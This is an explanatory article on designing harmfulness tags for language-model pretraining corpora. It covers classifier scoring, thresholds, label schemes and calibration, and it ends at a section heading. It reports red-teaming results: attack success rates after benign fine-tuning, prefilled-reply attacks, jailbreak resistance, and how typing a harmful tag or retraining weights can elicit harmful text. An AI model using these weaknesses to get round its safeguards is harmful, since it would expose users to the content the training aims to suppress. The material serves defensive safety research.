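# Designing harmfulness tags for language-model pretraining data

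## How a harmfulness tag teaches a language model

A harmfulness tag is a word or symbol that developers add to a language model's training text to mark nearby text as harmful or, in some designs, as safe. The harmful text stays in the training data. Developers use tags when they want a model to recognise harmful text without reproducing it.

A language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given some text, the context, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model runs through billions or trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and at each position a training procedure compares its prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty for a poor prediction, called the next-token loss, is the negative logarithm of the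 probability that the model gave to the true token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Over a text of n tokens the penalties add up:

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make this sum smaller. The sum is calculated the same way for a chemistry lesson and a death threat, so imitating either more accurately lowers it.

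Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually means further training on example conversations, including refusals of harmful requests. Refusals learned this late can be fragile. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a conventionally trained assistant on school mathematics problems, and the share of harmful requests it complied with nearly quadrupled. Such training on harmless data is called benign fine-tuning, and its side effects are one reason researchers began to work on safety during pretraining.

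A pretraining corpus is too large for people to read in full, so a smaller model, called a text classifier, gives each piece of text a harm score based on how harmful it is. Maini and colleagues use a scale from 0 for safe text to 5 for the most harmful. The developer chooses a threshold, and text that scores at or above it gets a tag.

Here is an invented line from a fraudster's manual in three versions. The capitals stand for whatever marker a developer picks.

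| Version | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| No tag | Tell her you work for the bank, then ask for the code on her phone. |
| Tag before | HARMFUL Tell her you work for the bank, then ask for the code on her phone. |
| Verdict after | Tell her you work for the bank, then ask for the code on her phone. UNSAFE |

The middle version is the layout used in conditional training. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses one marker for good text and another for bad. The last version is the layout used in safety reflections, the short verdicts that *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) inserts at regular intervals.

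### Two things to learn from one loss

Tags need no new training method. As Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe them in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, they are ordinary text that the model predicts like the rest, and the loss stays as it was. What changes is the sequence that the loss runs over. Write f for the label and x for the text. With the tag in front, the loss for the whole sequence is

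−log p(f) − log p(x | f)

and with the verdict behind it is

−log p(x) − log p(f | x).

The term p(x | f), the probability of the text given the tag, describes what kind of text follows each tag. A developer uses it by supplying a tag during generation. If the safe tag is placed before the answer, the model continues with the sort of text that followed safe tags in training. The term p(f | x), the probability of the tag given the text, is an estimate of harm. A developer uses it by reading the probability the model assigns to the tag at a given point. For example, the decoding method SafeBeam drops the candidate continuations after which a harmfulness tag is most likely.

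In principle either layout holds both quantities, because Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(harmful | x) = p(x | harmful) · p(harmful) / p(x)

Suppose 4% of all text is harmful and the fraudster's line is 50 times as probable after a harmful tag as after a safe one. The odds that the line is harmful are then 50 × 0.04 / 0.96, or about 2 to 1, which is a probability of 68%. To get this figure from a model trained with tags before the text, we have to run the line through it twice, once under each tag. A model trained with tags after the text gives the figure in one step. The two layouts are less distinct in a long document, because a tag before one passage also comes after another. The model therefore learns to predict from what it has just read whether harmful text is about to start.

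A developer can also train a model to respond to a tag without training it to predict the tag. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) inserts comments on the training text and puts a marker before each one, but leaves the marker out of the loss. The model is trained to predict what follows the marker, but not when the marker will appear. A harmfulness tag left out of the loss would still steer generation, but the probability the model assigns to it would be useless as a warning of harmful text.

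### What an untagged model has to guess

Labels matter even to a model that has never seen one. If a corpus mixes harmful and safe text, the probability of the next token is a weighted average over the labels:

p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains this identity with a corpus drawn from Wikipedia and Reddit. To predict well, a model must infer from the context which site it is reading, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can make it write like Reddit. According to the paper, whoever writes the context therefore controls the model's guess about the source.

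The same arithmetic shows how much a prompt can change a model's output when the label marks harm instead of a website. Suppose a harmful next word has a probability of 0.5 in harmful text and 0.01 in safe text. After a neutral opening that makes harmful text 2% likely, the untagged model gives the word a probability of 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.02. If a user instead opens with a page in the style of a fraud forum, the probability of the harmful label rises to 90%, and the word's probability rises to about 0.45. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but the prompt has changed the model's estimate of the label. A model that receives the safe label as an input doesn't have to infer it, so the term p(f | context) drops out, and the word's probability should stay near 0.01 under either opening.

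The identity holds exactly for the frequencies in a corpus, but a trained network only approximates those frequencies. A tag written into the text is also only one token of the context. If the classifier labeled every page correctly, the training data never pairs a safe tag with a page from a fraud forum. When a user produces that combination, the model has had no training examples of it, and the page may affect its predictions more than the tag does. Castillo and colleagues send their labels through a separate input for this reason.

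### Why tag harmful text instead of deleting it

Developers commonly delete harmful text from pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the language model's developers filtered sexual and similar content from the corpus and removed sensitive personal details. Deletion is simple, and it leaves no tag for anyone to misuse.

Before harmfulness tags existed, Korbak and colleagues held that deleting harmful text reduces a model's ability and variety. According to *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), deletion also leaves the model unable to handle unsafe input. To test this, Maini and colleagues pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters, gave them post-training that included refusals, fine-tuned them on mathematics problems and then measured the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests for which a model produces harmful output. The rate was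 38.8% with pretraining on the raw web data and 43.8% with pretraining only on text with a harm score of 0. Maini and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the model never having seen unsafe text and so not having learned how to respond to it.

The rise is evidence against a drastic form of deletion, since keeping only documents that score 0 removes far more than the harmful text. When Minder and colleagues ran a classifier from the same project over a different web corpus, 77.4% of documents scored 0 and only 4.7% scored 3 or more. On a corpus like that, the rule would discard more than a fifth of the documents, most of them only mildly sensitive. Some of the five points may come from losing ordinary writing about war, medicine or crime. The experiment also provides little evidence about tags by themselves. Maini and colleagues brought the rate down to 33.6% by adding harmful text rewritten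 with explanations, to 25.1% with example refusals and to 20.0% with moral lessons. Only the full recipe, which added harmfulness tags and SafeBeam, reached 8.4%.

Later results support this. Sam and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, found that training only on safe text from start to finish gave the least safe base models under ordinary sampling. But their other models all trained on rewritten harmful text and refusals, so the experiment compares deleting harmful text with replacing it. Minder and colleagues tested the question more directly. In one model of 3 billion parameters, they switched off the loss on every document scoring 3 or more, which amounts to deleting those documents. In others, they kept the documents and inserted comments that judged the text against a written set of values, and they added comments to an equal amount of harmless text. The models with comments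 were better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around refusals. In a smaller version of the experiment, they kept the comments but switched off the loss on the harmful documents, and the model followed the written values about as poorly as one trained without comments. The comments therefore seem to have worked partly because the model also learned from the harmful text.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest that including toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to suppress later without damaging unrelated concepts. A model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, so rare concepts end up sharing a direction with unrelated ones, and suppressing a rare concept damages the others. They pretrained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding posts from 4chan, an internet forum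 known for abuse, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, separated toxic from harmless text slightly but reliably better in the model with 25% forum posts than in the one trained only on clean text.

The effect on behaviour was larger. On a test that scores toxicity from 0 to 100, training on 10% forum text raised the base model's score from 41.4 to 49.5. The researchers then steered both models by shifting their activations away from toxicity as they generated text. Weak steering lowered the score to 36.3 for the model trained on clean data and 16.3 for the model trained with forum text, with almost the same loss of fluency. The benefit was largest at around 10% forum text and shrank at higher percentages.

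This result supports keeping harmful text in the training data, but it gives less support to tagging it, because the forum posts in the corpus were unlabelled. In the same comparison, two older methods that write a toxicity rating or a warning sentence into the training text scored 22.0 and 19.0. Both did worse than weak steering of the model trained on the untagged mixture, and both reduced fluency more. The models were small, and the test measured only toxic language. Still, a developer could accept the whole argument for exposure and control the model without tags.

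### What only removal can do

The strongest evidence for deleting harmful documents concerns factual knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents on biology that could help someone build a weapon. The filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions about that biology and showed no loss in unrelated subjects. They kept doing poorly on those questions through 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. However, they could still use dangerous facts that appeared in the prompt, for instance from a web search.

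A tag cannot offer this kind of protection, because a tagged passage still counts in the loss and the model learns its contents. By construction, p(x | harmful) is a model of harmful text, and anyone who can type the harmful tag or retrain the weights has a way to elicit such text.

O'Brien and colleagues reconcile their result with the earlier ones by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge, such as a laboratory protocol, is precise and comes from a few documents, so removing those documents removes it. A propensity, such as rudeness or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can pick it up from almost anything. They tested this idea by attacking the filtered model from *Safety Pretraining*. Compared with the unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning and much easier to corrupt with a few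 examples of harmful answers in the prompt. Both models were small, and the researchers warn against assuming that large ones behave the same way.

Even for knowledge, the line between harmful and harmless text can be hard to draw. *Beyond Safe Data* describes an experiment with invented drug effects. Stating that a drug causes heart failure counts as harmless, since patients ask about side effects, but naming a drug in response to a request for one that causes heart failure counts as harmful. Li, Tang and their co-authors deleted every statement of the harmful kind. The model still inferred many of the answers by reversing the harmless statements, and it gave them in 30.6% of attacks that supplied the start of its reply and in 43.2% after benign fine-tuning. Deleting the side effects as well reduced both rates to nearly zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. A model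 with safety reflections kept the side effects and its accuracy, with attack rates of 7.6% and 2.2%.

The model in that experiment had only 135 million parameters, and its world was built so that every forbidden answer was the mirror image of a permitted fact. Weapons biology is probably harder to reconstruct from the data left after the whole topic is deleted. Deletion therefore seems to suit narrow bodies of dangerous fact that ordinary users can do without, while tagging may suit abuse, fraud, incitement and other text whose harm comes from what a model does with it. A developer can use both methods on the same corpus.

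### A corpus to tag

Suppose a corpus contains 1 billion passages, which are the units of text that the developer scores and tags. Each passage is 100 tokens long, and 4% of the passages are harmful. The corpus then holds 100 billion tokens, of which 4 billion are in the 40 million harmful passages. This share is close to the 4.7% of documents that Minder and colleagues flagged, although many of their flags were false alarms. Deleting the harmful passages would shrink the corpus by 4%, while adding a one-token tag to each of them would lengthen it by 0.04%.

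The cost of the tags themselves is therefore trivial, and the difficulty lies in the decisions around them. In the order in which a developer meets them, they are:

1. **Score and threshold.** Which classifier rates the billion passages, and how high must a harm score be before a passage gets a tag?
2. **Number of labels.** Is there a tag for harmful text only, a second one for safe text, or a set of grades or categories?
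3. **Unit of text.** Does a tag cover a sentence, a 100-token passage or a whole document?
4. **Position.** Does the tag stand before the text, inside it or after it?
5. **Form.** Is the tag a special token, meaning a new vocabulary item with no meaning before training, or ordinary words, or a signal that reaches the model through a separate input?
6. **Tagged share.** What fraction of all passages carries a tag: the full 4%, less, or every passage in the corpus?
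7. **Timing.** Do tags appear from the first token of pretraining or only later, and does training end with a stretch of text that has none?

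## Scoring the text and setting the threshold

The language model learns what the tags mean only from which passages have them, not from the definition of harm behind the scores and the threshold. It therefore learns from the scoring mistakes too.

### How Safety Pretraining scores text

Maini and colleagues began with a written rubric that rates how suitable a text is for the general public, including schools. A text gets the highest score that applies to anything in it, and lesser problems do not add up to a higher score.

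| Score | What earns it (examples) |
|---|---|
| 0 | No profanity, adult themes, violence or illegal activity |
| 1 | Mild swearing, passing references to alcohol or romance |
| 2 | Minor insults, mild medical or financial advice without a disclaimer, brief mentions of politics or religion |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, moderate violence, brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime |
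| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, detailed references to illegal activities, encouragement of self-harm |
| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, instructions for illegal or harmful acts, personal data published without consent |

In the rubric's worked example, a call to overthrow a corrupt government scores 4. The fraudster's line from the running example would score 5 because it is an instruction for a crime. A short newspaper report of a stabbing would score about 3, since even a brief mention of a crime counts, although few people would call the report dangerous. A threshold of 3 would therefore catch a good deal of journalism and history along with the abuse. Unlike this rubric, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu et al., 2025) sorts harmful web pages by intent into "topical" and "toxic", and the stabbing report would presumably count as topical.

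Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, apply the rubric to a sample of web text and give a short reason for each score. They kept some of these labels aside for testing. To score a whole pretraining corpus they used two other models:

- **An embedding classifier.** The model gte-base, with 137 million parameters, converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a final layer assigns a score from 0 to 5. It reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so a longer text gets the highest score of any of its chunks.
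- **A general language model.** Qwen 2.5-7B, with about 7 billion parameters, reads the same rubric as GPT-4o-mini and answers with a score.

The harm score is the higher of the two results.

Most web text scores 0, so a classifier that always predicted 0 would usually be right. To counter this, the researchers added 9,000 toxic examples from 4chan and two research datasets to 30,000 ordinary web texts. They also multiplied the training loss on every example scoring above 0 by a factor λ, which they set to 100 for the larger embedding models. A larger λ makes the classifier catch more harmful text but also raise more false alarms. The researchers generally chose values that favoured recall.

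Small language models scored harmfulness poorly. LLaMA 3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. The smaller LLaMA model gave a 3 to a regional climate forecast, and Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, with "illegal activity" as the reason. The LLaMA models often assigned a 4 or 5 where both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers assigned a 0. The researchers had already started each model's answer for it to fix a formatting problem, so the model could not reason before answering.

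The comparison below uses the held-out labels. Recall at a threshold of 3 is the share of texts GPT-4o-mini scored 3 or more that the scorer also scored 3 or more. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, averaged here over the six scores.

| Scorer | F1 | Recall at threshold 1 | Recall at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | – | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| LLaMA Guard (safety classifier) | – | 10.4% | 26.5% |
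| gte-base | 0.41 | 77.5% | 68.2% |
| gte-large | 0.45 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.35 | 89.4% | 52.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 0.33 | 90.1% | 78.2% |
| Higher of gte-base and Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.36 | 95.4% | 74.8% |

Taking the higher of the two scores raises recall because each scorer catches some texts that the other misses. At a threshold of 3, gte-base misses 32% of the harmful texts, Qwen misses 48%, and the combination misses 25%. If the two scorers' misses were unrelated, the combination would miss only 15%, so some harmful texts are evidently hard for both.

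The combination also includes the false alarms of both scorers, which helps explain why its F1 is lower than that of gte-base alone. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that it gives too many harmless texts a score above 0. The comparison doesn't include precision, and a bad scorer can have high recall, since one that gave every text a 5 would reach 100%. LLaMA 3.1-8B, which mistook the sunglasses for a danger, has the highest recall at a threshold of 3.

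The embedding models did well for their size, with gte-large ahead of Qwen on F1 and on recall at a threshold of 3. OpenAI similarly reports in *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform a model that judges text by a written policy, and that such a model can be slow and expensive to run. For a billion passages, these findings favour writing the rubric for a strong model, collecting its labels and training a small classifier on them.

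### Which score triggers the tag

Maini and colleagues insert tags into every segment "identified as unsafe" by the scoring and never into safe text. In describing this step, they do not give the score at which a segment counts as unsafe, and they use different cutoffs elsewhere in the paper. Their safe-only training set contains only texts that score 0, which treats any text scoring 1 or higher as unsafe. They rewrote texts scoring 1 to 3 in an educational style and built example refusals from those scoring 4 and 5.

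The missing threshold greatly affects how much text gets the tag. In the web corpus of Minder and colleagues, a threshold of 1 would tag 22.6% of documents, covering anything unsuitable for a small child. A threshold of 3 would tag 4.7%, coming closer to the usual idea of harmful text but still including the stabbing report. A developer who wants to reproduce the drop in attack success rate to 8.4% has to settle the threshold first.

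Another problem is that Maini and colleagues tuned their scorers for filtering, not tagging. They prioritized recall at a threshold of 1 to keep unsafe text out of the safe training set. A filter that is too strict only loses some harmless text, but when the same scores decide where tags go, each false positive trains the model on harmless text marked as harmful.

### Ways to set the threshold

Korbak and colleagues chose their threshold by experiment. For toxicity, they scored each sentence with Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, which estimates the probability that the sentence is toxic. A sentence gets the good marker if that probability is at most 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, their published threshold, and the bad marker otherwise.

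Read literally, this can't be right. A negative probability is never above zero, so no sentence could reach a positive threshold, and all of them would be bad. The number makes sense as a limit on the toxicity probability itself:

good if toxicity ≤ 0.00056, which is the same as reward ≥ −0.00056

The documentation for their code, *pretraining with human feedback*, is consistent with this reading because it describes the score as the toxicity probability, without the minus sign.

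The threshold is so low that a sentence with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic gets the bad marker. The marker therefore means something like "not among the cleanest sentences". Korbak and colleagues were just as strict in their other two tasks, where they set the threshold at 0. A sentence got the bad marker if it contained one detected piece of personal data, and a line of code got it for one breach of the Python style guide.

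To find these values, they trained models with several thresholds and compared the average toxicity of the text each model generated. They also measured how far each model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-3, a much larger model, and used this as a rough measure of lost ability. With the chosen threshold, average toxicity was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers. But Detoxify supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so the search may have favoured a threshold that fits Detoxify's mistakes.

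Researchers at Anthropic similarly tuned a threshold for deleting documents. They scored each document for harmfulness and removed those above the threshold. Moving the threshold changed the balance between safety and usefulness. Filtering lowered a medium-sized model's score on a test of harmful capabilities from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing gives 25%), with no significant drop on general benchmarks.

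In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) scored text with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, and put either a toxicity rating or an instruction in front of it. Samples scoring 0.5 or more were eligible for the toxic label and samples below 0.1 for the non-toxic one. They left the text in between, about 61% of the corpus, unmarked. This avoids labeling text where the classifier's scores are least certain.

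They did not test other values for these two thresholds, but in models of 357 million parameters they did vary the threshold of a rival method, which replaced toxic samples with non-toxic ones. Stricter filtering reduced toxicity further, but at the thresholds they tried it did not reduce it as much as labelling did. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic was 0.36 for the unfiltered model, 0.29 with a threshold of 0.5, 0.25 with 0.4 and 0.23 with 0.35. For the labelled model, which was trained with instructions, it was 0.15 when the non-toxic instruction came before the prompt.

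A developer can also set the threshold at a percentile, for example by tagging the worst 5% of passages, whatever their scores. Korbak and colleagues used a percentile for the filtered model that they compared with conditional training. They explained on the forum LessWrong that they kept the 25% of documents with the best scores and trained on them four times.

A percentile threshold fixes the number of tags in advance, and it still works if the classifier's scores are all too high or too low. But the number of tags then does not depend on how many passages are harmful. In the running example, tagging the worst 10% would produce 100 million tags for 40 million harmful passages, so tag precision could not exceed 40% even with a perfect ranking. Tagging the worst 1% would leave at least 30 million harmful passages untagged. To choose a good percentile, the developer must already know what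 share of the passages is harmful.

### How far a small change moves the line

The number of tags depends heavily on the threshold, because the scores of ordinary text cluster near zero. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) filtered C4, a large web corpus, with Perspective API, which scores text from 0 to 1. Removing every document that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the corpus, while a threshold of 0.1 left 57% and 0.05 left only 22%. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 removed another 131 million documents.

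The table shows how much text a harmfulness tag would cover at each threshold in C4 and in the mixed corpus of web pages, books and code that Prabhumoye and colleagues used.

| Perspective threshold | C4 documents above it (Welbl and colleagues) | Samples above it (Prabhumoye and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 78% | – |
| 0.1 | 43% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 26% |
| 0.4 | – | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 4% |

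A threshold of 0.5 tags about seven times as much text in one corpus as in the other, C4. One likely reason is that the makers of C4 had already removed pages containing words from a list of insults and vulgar terms. The two corpora were also scored in different units of text, which affects the scores. Prabhumoye and colleagues got 0.09 when they scored one document whole and 0.21 when they split it into pieces of 2,000 characters and averaged the results.

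Welbl and colleagues also measured how each threshold affected their 1.4-billion-parameter model. On the documents least likely to be toxic, the loss was 2.30 without filtering, 2.33 with a threshold of 0.2 and 2.32 with 0.1. At 0.05 it rose to 2.47, and the model's overall loss was about that of an unfiltered model a third its size. The documents between 0.05 and 0.1 seem to have been mostly ordinary writing that was useful for training. Removing them lowered the chance of at least one toxic continuation only from 0.20 to 0.17 after harmless prompts, but from 0.56 to 0.41 after toxic ones.

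A low threshold does less damage when text is tagged than when it is deleted, but it changes what the labels mean. A threshold of 0.05 on C4 would put the harmful tag on more than three quarters of the corpus.

Thresholds do not carry over from one classifier to another. A limit of 0.05 is strict on Perspective API but would be lenient on Detoxify, which gave text from an ordinary model an average score of 0.0141. The scales can also measure different things. Welbl and colleagues point out that a Perspective score is the probability that a text is toxic, so a text scored 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scored 0.5, but not necessarily worse. Maini and colleagues use a rubric that grades severity instead. A developer who wants to tag only serious harm can raise the threshold on a severity scale, but raising it on a probability scale would select blatant toxicity, including minor insults,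 and miss veiled threats.

### Two kinds of error in the running example

The corpus has 40 million harmful passages and 960 million harmless ones. Tag recall is the share of harmful passages that get a tag, and tag precision is the share of tagged passages that are harmful. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless passages that get a tag. If h is the harmful share of the corpus, r the recall and a the false alarm rate, then

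tag precision = r·h / [r·h + a·(1 − h)]

harmful share of untagged text = (1 − r)·h / [(1 − r)·h + (1 − a)·(1 − h)]

Suppose that the developer is choosing between two thresholds on the same classifier.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tag recall | 90% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Harmful passages with a tag | 36 million | 24 million |
| Harmless passages with a tag | 48 million | 4.8 million |
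| All tagged passages | 84 million | 28.8 million |
| Tag precision | 43% | 83% |
| Harmful passages without a tag | 4 million | 16 million |
| Harmful share of untagged text | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Most of the tags at the low threshold are wrong, even with a false alarm rate of 5%, because harmless passages outnumber harmful ones by 24 to 1. This ratio also varies by source. In the corpus of Prabhumoye and colleagues, 18% of the samples from one collection of books scored 0.5 or more, compared with 0.1% in a collection of medical research summaries. The low threshold would have a precision of 80% if 18% of passages were harmful, but under 2% if only 0.1% were.

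Which error matters more depends on how the developer will use the tag.

**Steering generation.** Recall matters most here, because the model learns to treat the harmful passages that the classifier misses as safe. The low threshold reduces the harmful share of the text treated as safe from 4% to 0.4%, but it also tags 5% of the harmless passages as harmful. The very low threshold of Korbak and colleagues is therefore reasonable for conditional training, where wrongly marking a clean sentence as bad does little damage. False alarms do more damage when they are concentrated in one subject. If half of all medical writing is tagged harmful, a model steered towards safe text will tend to avoid medicine.

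SafeBeam ranks candidate continuations only against each other, so it doesn't matter if all the tag probabilities are somewhat too high. A model that copied the classifier perfectly would tag harmful text at 18 times the rate of harmless text at the low threshold, and at 120 times the rate at the high one. Either ratio is enough to rank most pairs correctly. The greater danger is that the classifier misses a whole type of harm, because the model then wouldn't be trained to predict the tag for it.

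If the developer stops a reply whenever the tag probability passes a fixed level, most of these alarms will be false. Suppose one reply in a thousand is harmful and the model makes the same errors as the classifier. Then 98 of every 100 alarms would be false at the low threshold and 89 at the high threshold, which would raise about a ninth as many alarms.

Maini and colleagues want the tag to help the model form separate internal representations of safe and unsafe text. Random false alarms add noise to that training signal, but consistent ones teach the model the wrong distinction. For example, if the classifier reacts to the names of minority groups, the model can learn to associate those names with unsafe text.

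Using both thresholds, as Prabhumoye and colleagues did, avoids part of the conflict. In the running example, the developer would put a harmful tag on the 28.8 million passages above the high threshold and a safe tag on the 916 million below the low one. The harmful tag would be right 83% of the time, and only 0.4% of the passages tagged safe would be harmful. The remaining 55.2 million passages, 22% of them harmful, would have no tag. When a developer asked for safe text, the model would draw mainly on the tagged passages.

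### Recalibrating on a hand-labelled sample

The developer can't do any of these calculations without knowing the recall and false alarm rate on their own corpus, and published figures are a weak guide to them. Maini and colleagues' recall figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini on educational web text, and Perspective API was trained on forum comments. The same score can also mean different things in different collections. When Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate the output of their most strongly detoxified models, the raters judged most of the texts with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be harmless. That output contained little toxic text, so most of the high scores were false alarms.

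The remedy is to have people label a sample of the actual corpus. A purely random sample is inefficient, since 1,000 passages would contain only about 40 harmful ones. Welbl and colleagues had the same problem with their model's output and solved it by picking more high-scoring texts than chance would and weighting the ratings to compensate. For the running example, the procedure goes as follows:

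1. Divide the corpus into bands by harm score. With the two thresholds above, there are 28.8 million passages in the top band, 55.2 million in the middle and 916 million at the bottom.
2. Draw passages at random within each band and have several people judge each one against a written definition of harm, without seeing its score.
3. Multiply the harmful share in each band by the size of the band. If 417 of 500 passages in the top band are harmful, the band holds about 24 million harmful passages.
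4. Add up the bands above each possible threshold to get its recall and precision, and choose the threshold that suits the use of the tag.

The bottom band needs the most labels, although almost everything in it is harmless. Suppose reviewers read 500 passages there and find 2 harmful ones. The best estimate is about 4 million missed harmful passages, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 million to 13 million. The recall of the low threshold could then be anything from 73% to 99%. With 5,000 labels and 22 harmful passages, the range narrows to 86% to 93%.

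Human labels are also imperfect because raters disagree. In a study by Welbl and colleagues, at least three people rated each text, and their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement arose because people judge things like sarcasm and political anger differently. A developer can reduce it with a narrower definition, or leave a gap between two thresholds to account for passages on which raters disagree.

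Because the harmful share varies widely between sources, it is worth sampling each large source separately, and the threshold for books may differ from the one for research papers. The scorer also has to stay the same between calibration and tagging. Prabhumoye and colleagues warn that the company behind Perspective API updates its models regularly, so the same passage may score differently a few months later. With a downloaded classifier, the developer can keep using the version they calibrated with the reviewers' labels.

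## Two labels, graded scores or categories of harm

With a single threshold, a passage that barely reaches it gets the same tag as the worst passage in the corpus. A developer can keep more of the classifier's output by using more labels. The table shows the tags that five invented passages would get under four schemes. The levels follow the rubric of Maini and colleagues, and the first two schemes use a threshold of 2.

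| Passage | One tag | Pair of tags | Levels | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A soup recipe | none | SAFE | 0 | none |
| "Take an aspirin for that headache." | HARMFUL | HARMFUL | 2 | MEDICAL |
| "You're an idiot." | HARMFUL | HARMFUL | 2 | INSULT |
| The fraudster's line | HARMFUL | HARMFUL | 5 | FRAUD |
| "I'm coming to your house with a knife." | HARMFUL | HARMFUL | 5 | VIOLENCE |

### What a user can ask for

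Maini and colleagues score text on six levels but write only one tag into it. A model trained this way learns how likely the tag is at any point, so a developer can steer generation away from the tag, as SafeBeam does, or stop a reply when the tag becomes likely. There is no safe tag to put in front of a prompt, and the untagged text includes both safe text and every harmful passage that the classifier missed. However, an ordinary prompt has no tag either, so it already looks like the text that the classifier let through.

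With a pair of tags, the developer can ask for safe text directly. An early example, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), continued the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-2 with a toxic or non-toxic marker in front of documents. Korbak and colleagues used a good and a bad marker from the start of pretraining. Because safe passages have their own tag, the developer can also leave doubtful passages untagged.

Levels allow finer requests. A tool for crime novelists could ask for level 3 and a children's encyclopedia for level 0. The model also learns a probability for each level, and the developer can add these up:

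p(score of 3 or more | x) = p(3 | x) + p(4 | x) + p(5 | x)

Graded scores let the developer change the threshold for harmfulness after training. A binary tag fixes that threshold before training, so the developer can adjust only how probable it must be, according to the model, that a passage exceeds it.

Categories let a user exclude one kind of text and keep another. For example, a health service could avoid insults and still give medical advice, which the binary tags and levels in the table above don't allow.

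### What two labels lose

A binary tag can rank harms in the wrong order. Suppose a model is choosing between two continuations, a plain insult and a veiled threat. It gives the insult a 90% probability of being at level 2 and a 10% probability of being at level 0. It gives the threat a 40% probability of being at level 5 and a 60% probability of being at level 0, because the wording might be innocent. If one tag covers everything at level 2 or above, its probability is 90% for the insult and 40% for the threat, so SafeBeam would drop the insult before the threat. With levels, the developer can rank the two by the probability of a score of 3 or more, which is zero for the insult and 40% for the threat. A binary tag with a threshold of 3 would produce the same ranking, but then the model would have no tag for insults.

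A low threshold also makes the harmful tag describe mostly mild content. If every document scoring at least 1 in the web corpus of Minder and colleagues had the same tag, 79% of the tagged documents would score only 1 or 2. The model would learn "harmful" mainly from mild swearing, passing mentions of alcohol and the like.

One experiment suggests that doubtful text needs different treatment from blatant text. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025), researchers continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model that had seen very little toxic text. About 5% of the 4 billion new tokens came from toxic Reddit documents, and a sentence classifier helped sort toxic tokens into "possibly" and "definitely" toxic. One version of the method used an unlikelihood loss, which penalises the model for giving a token a high probability. Penalising the possibly toxic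 tokens slightly reduced the model's performance, so the researchers applied the penalty only to the definitely toxic ones. The method changes the loss and adds no tags, but a developer with only a single "harmful" label could not have separated the two groups.

### What extra levels cost

Each additional level divides the same harmful text into smaller groups. In the running example, a top level covering 0.1% of passages would contain 1 million passages, or 100 million tokens, while a single harmful tag would cover 4 billion tokens.

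That may still be enough. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) taught a model five category tags with about 10,000 example refusals, an average of 2,000 per tag. However, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, which had finished pretraining and could already distinguish most of the categories. A model early in pretraining has to learn each concept along with its tag, and the tag appears in one of every 1,000 passages.

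Classification errors are probably the bigger problem, because they affect the smallest level most. Suppose level 4 holds 9 million passages and level 5 holds 1 million, and the classifier mislabels 10% of the level 4 passages as level 5 and 20% of the level 5 passages as level 4. The level 5 tag then covers 800,000 correct passages and 900,000 that belong at level 4, so its precision is 47%. If the classifier also puts one in a thousand harmless passages at level 5, that adds another 960,000 errors and precision falls to 30%. With one tag for both levels, mistakes between them would not matter, and 91% of the tags would be right even with the 960,000 false alarms.

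Existing scorers make mistakes like these. The combined scorer of Maini and colleagues detects nearly all the texts that deserve a score above 0 but is much less reliable at assigning the exact score. A developer who wrote its six scores into the corpus as six tags would train the model on labels that are often wrong.

### Whether the model knows that 4 lies between 3 and 5

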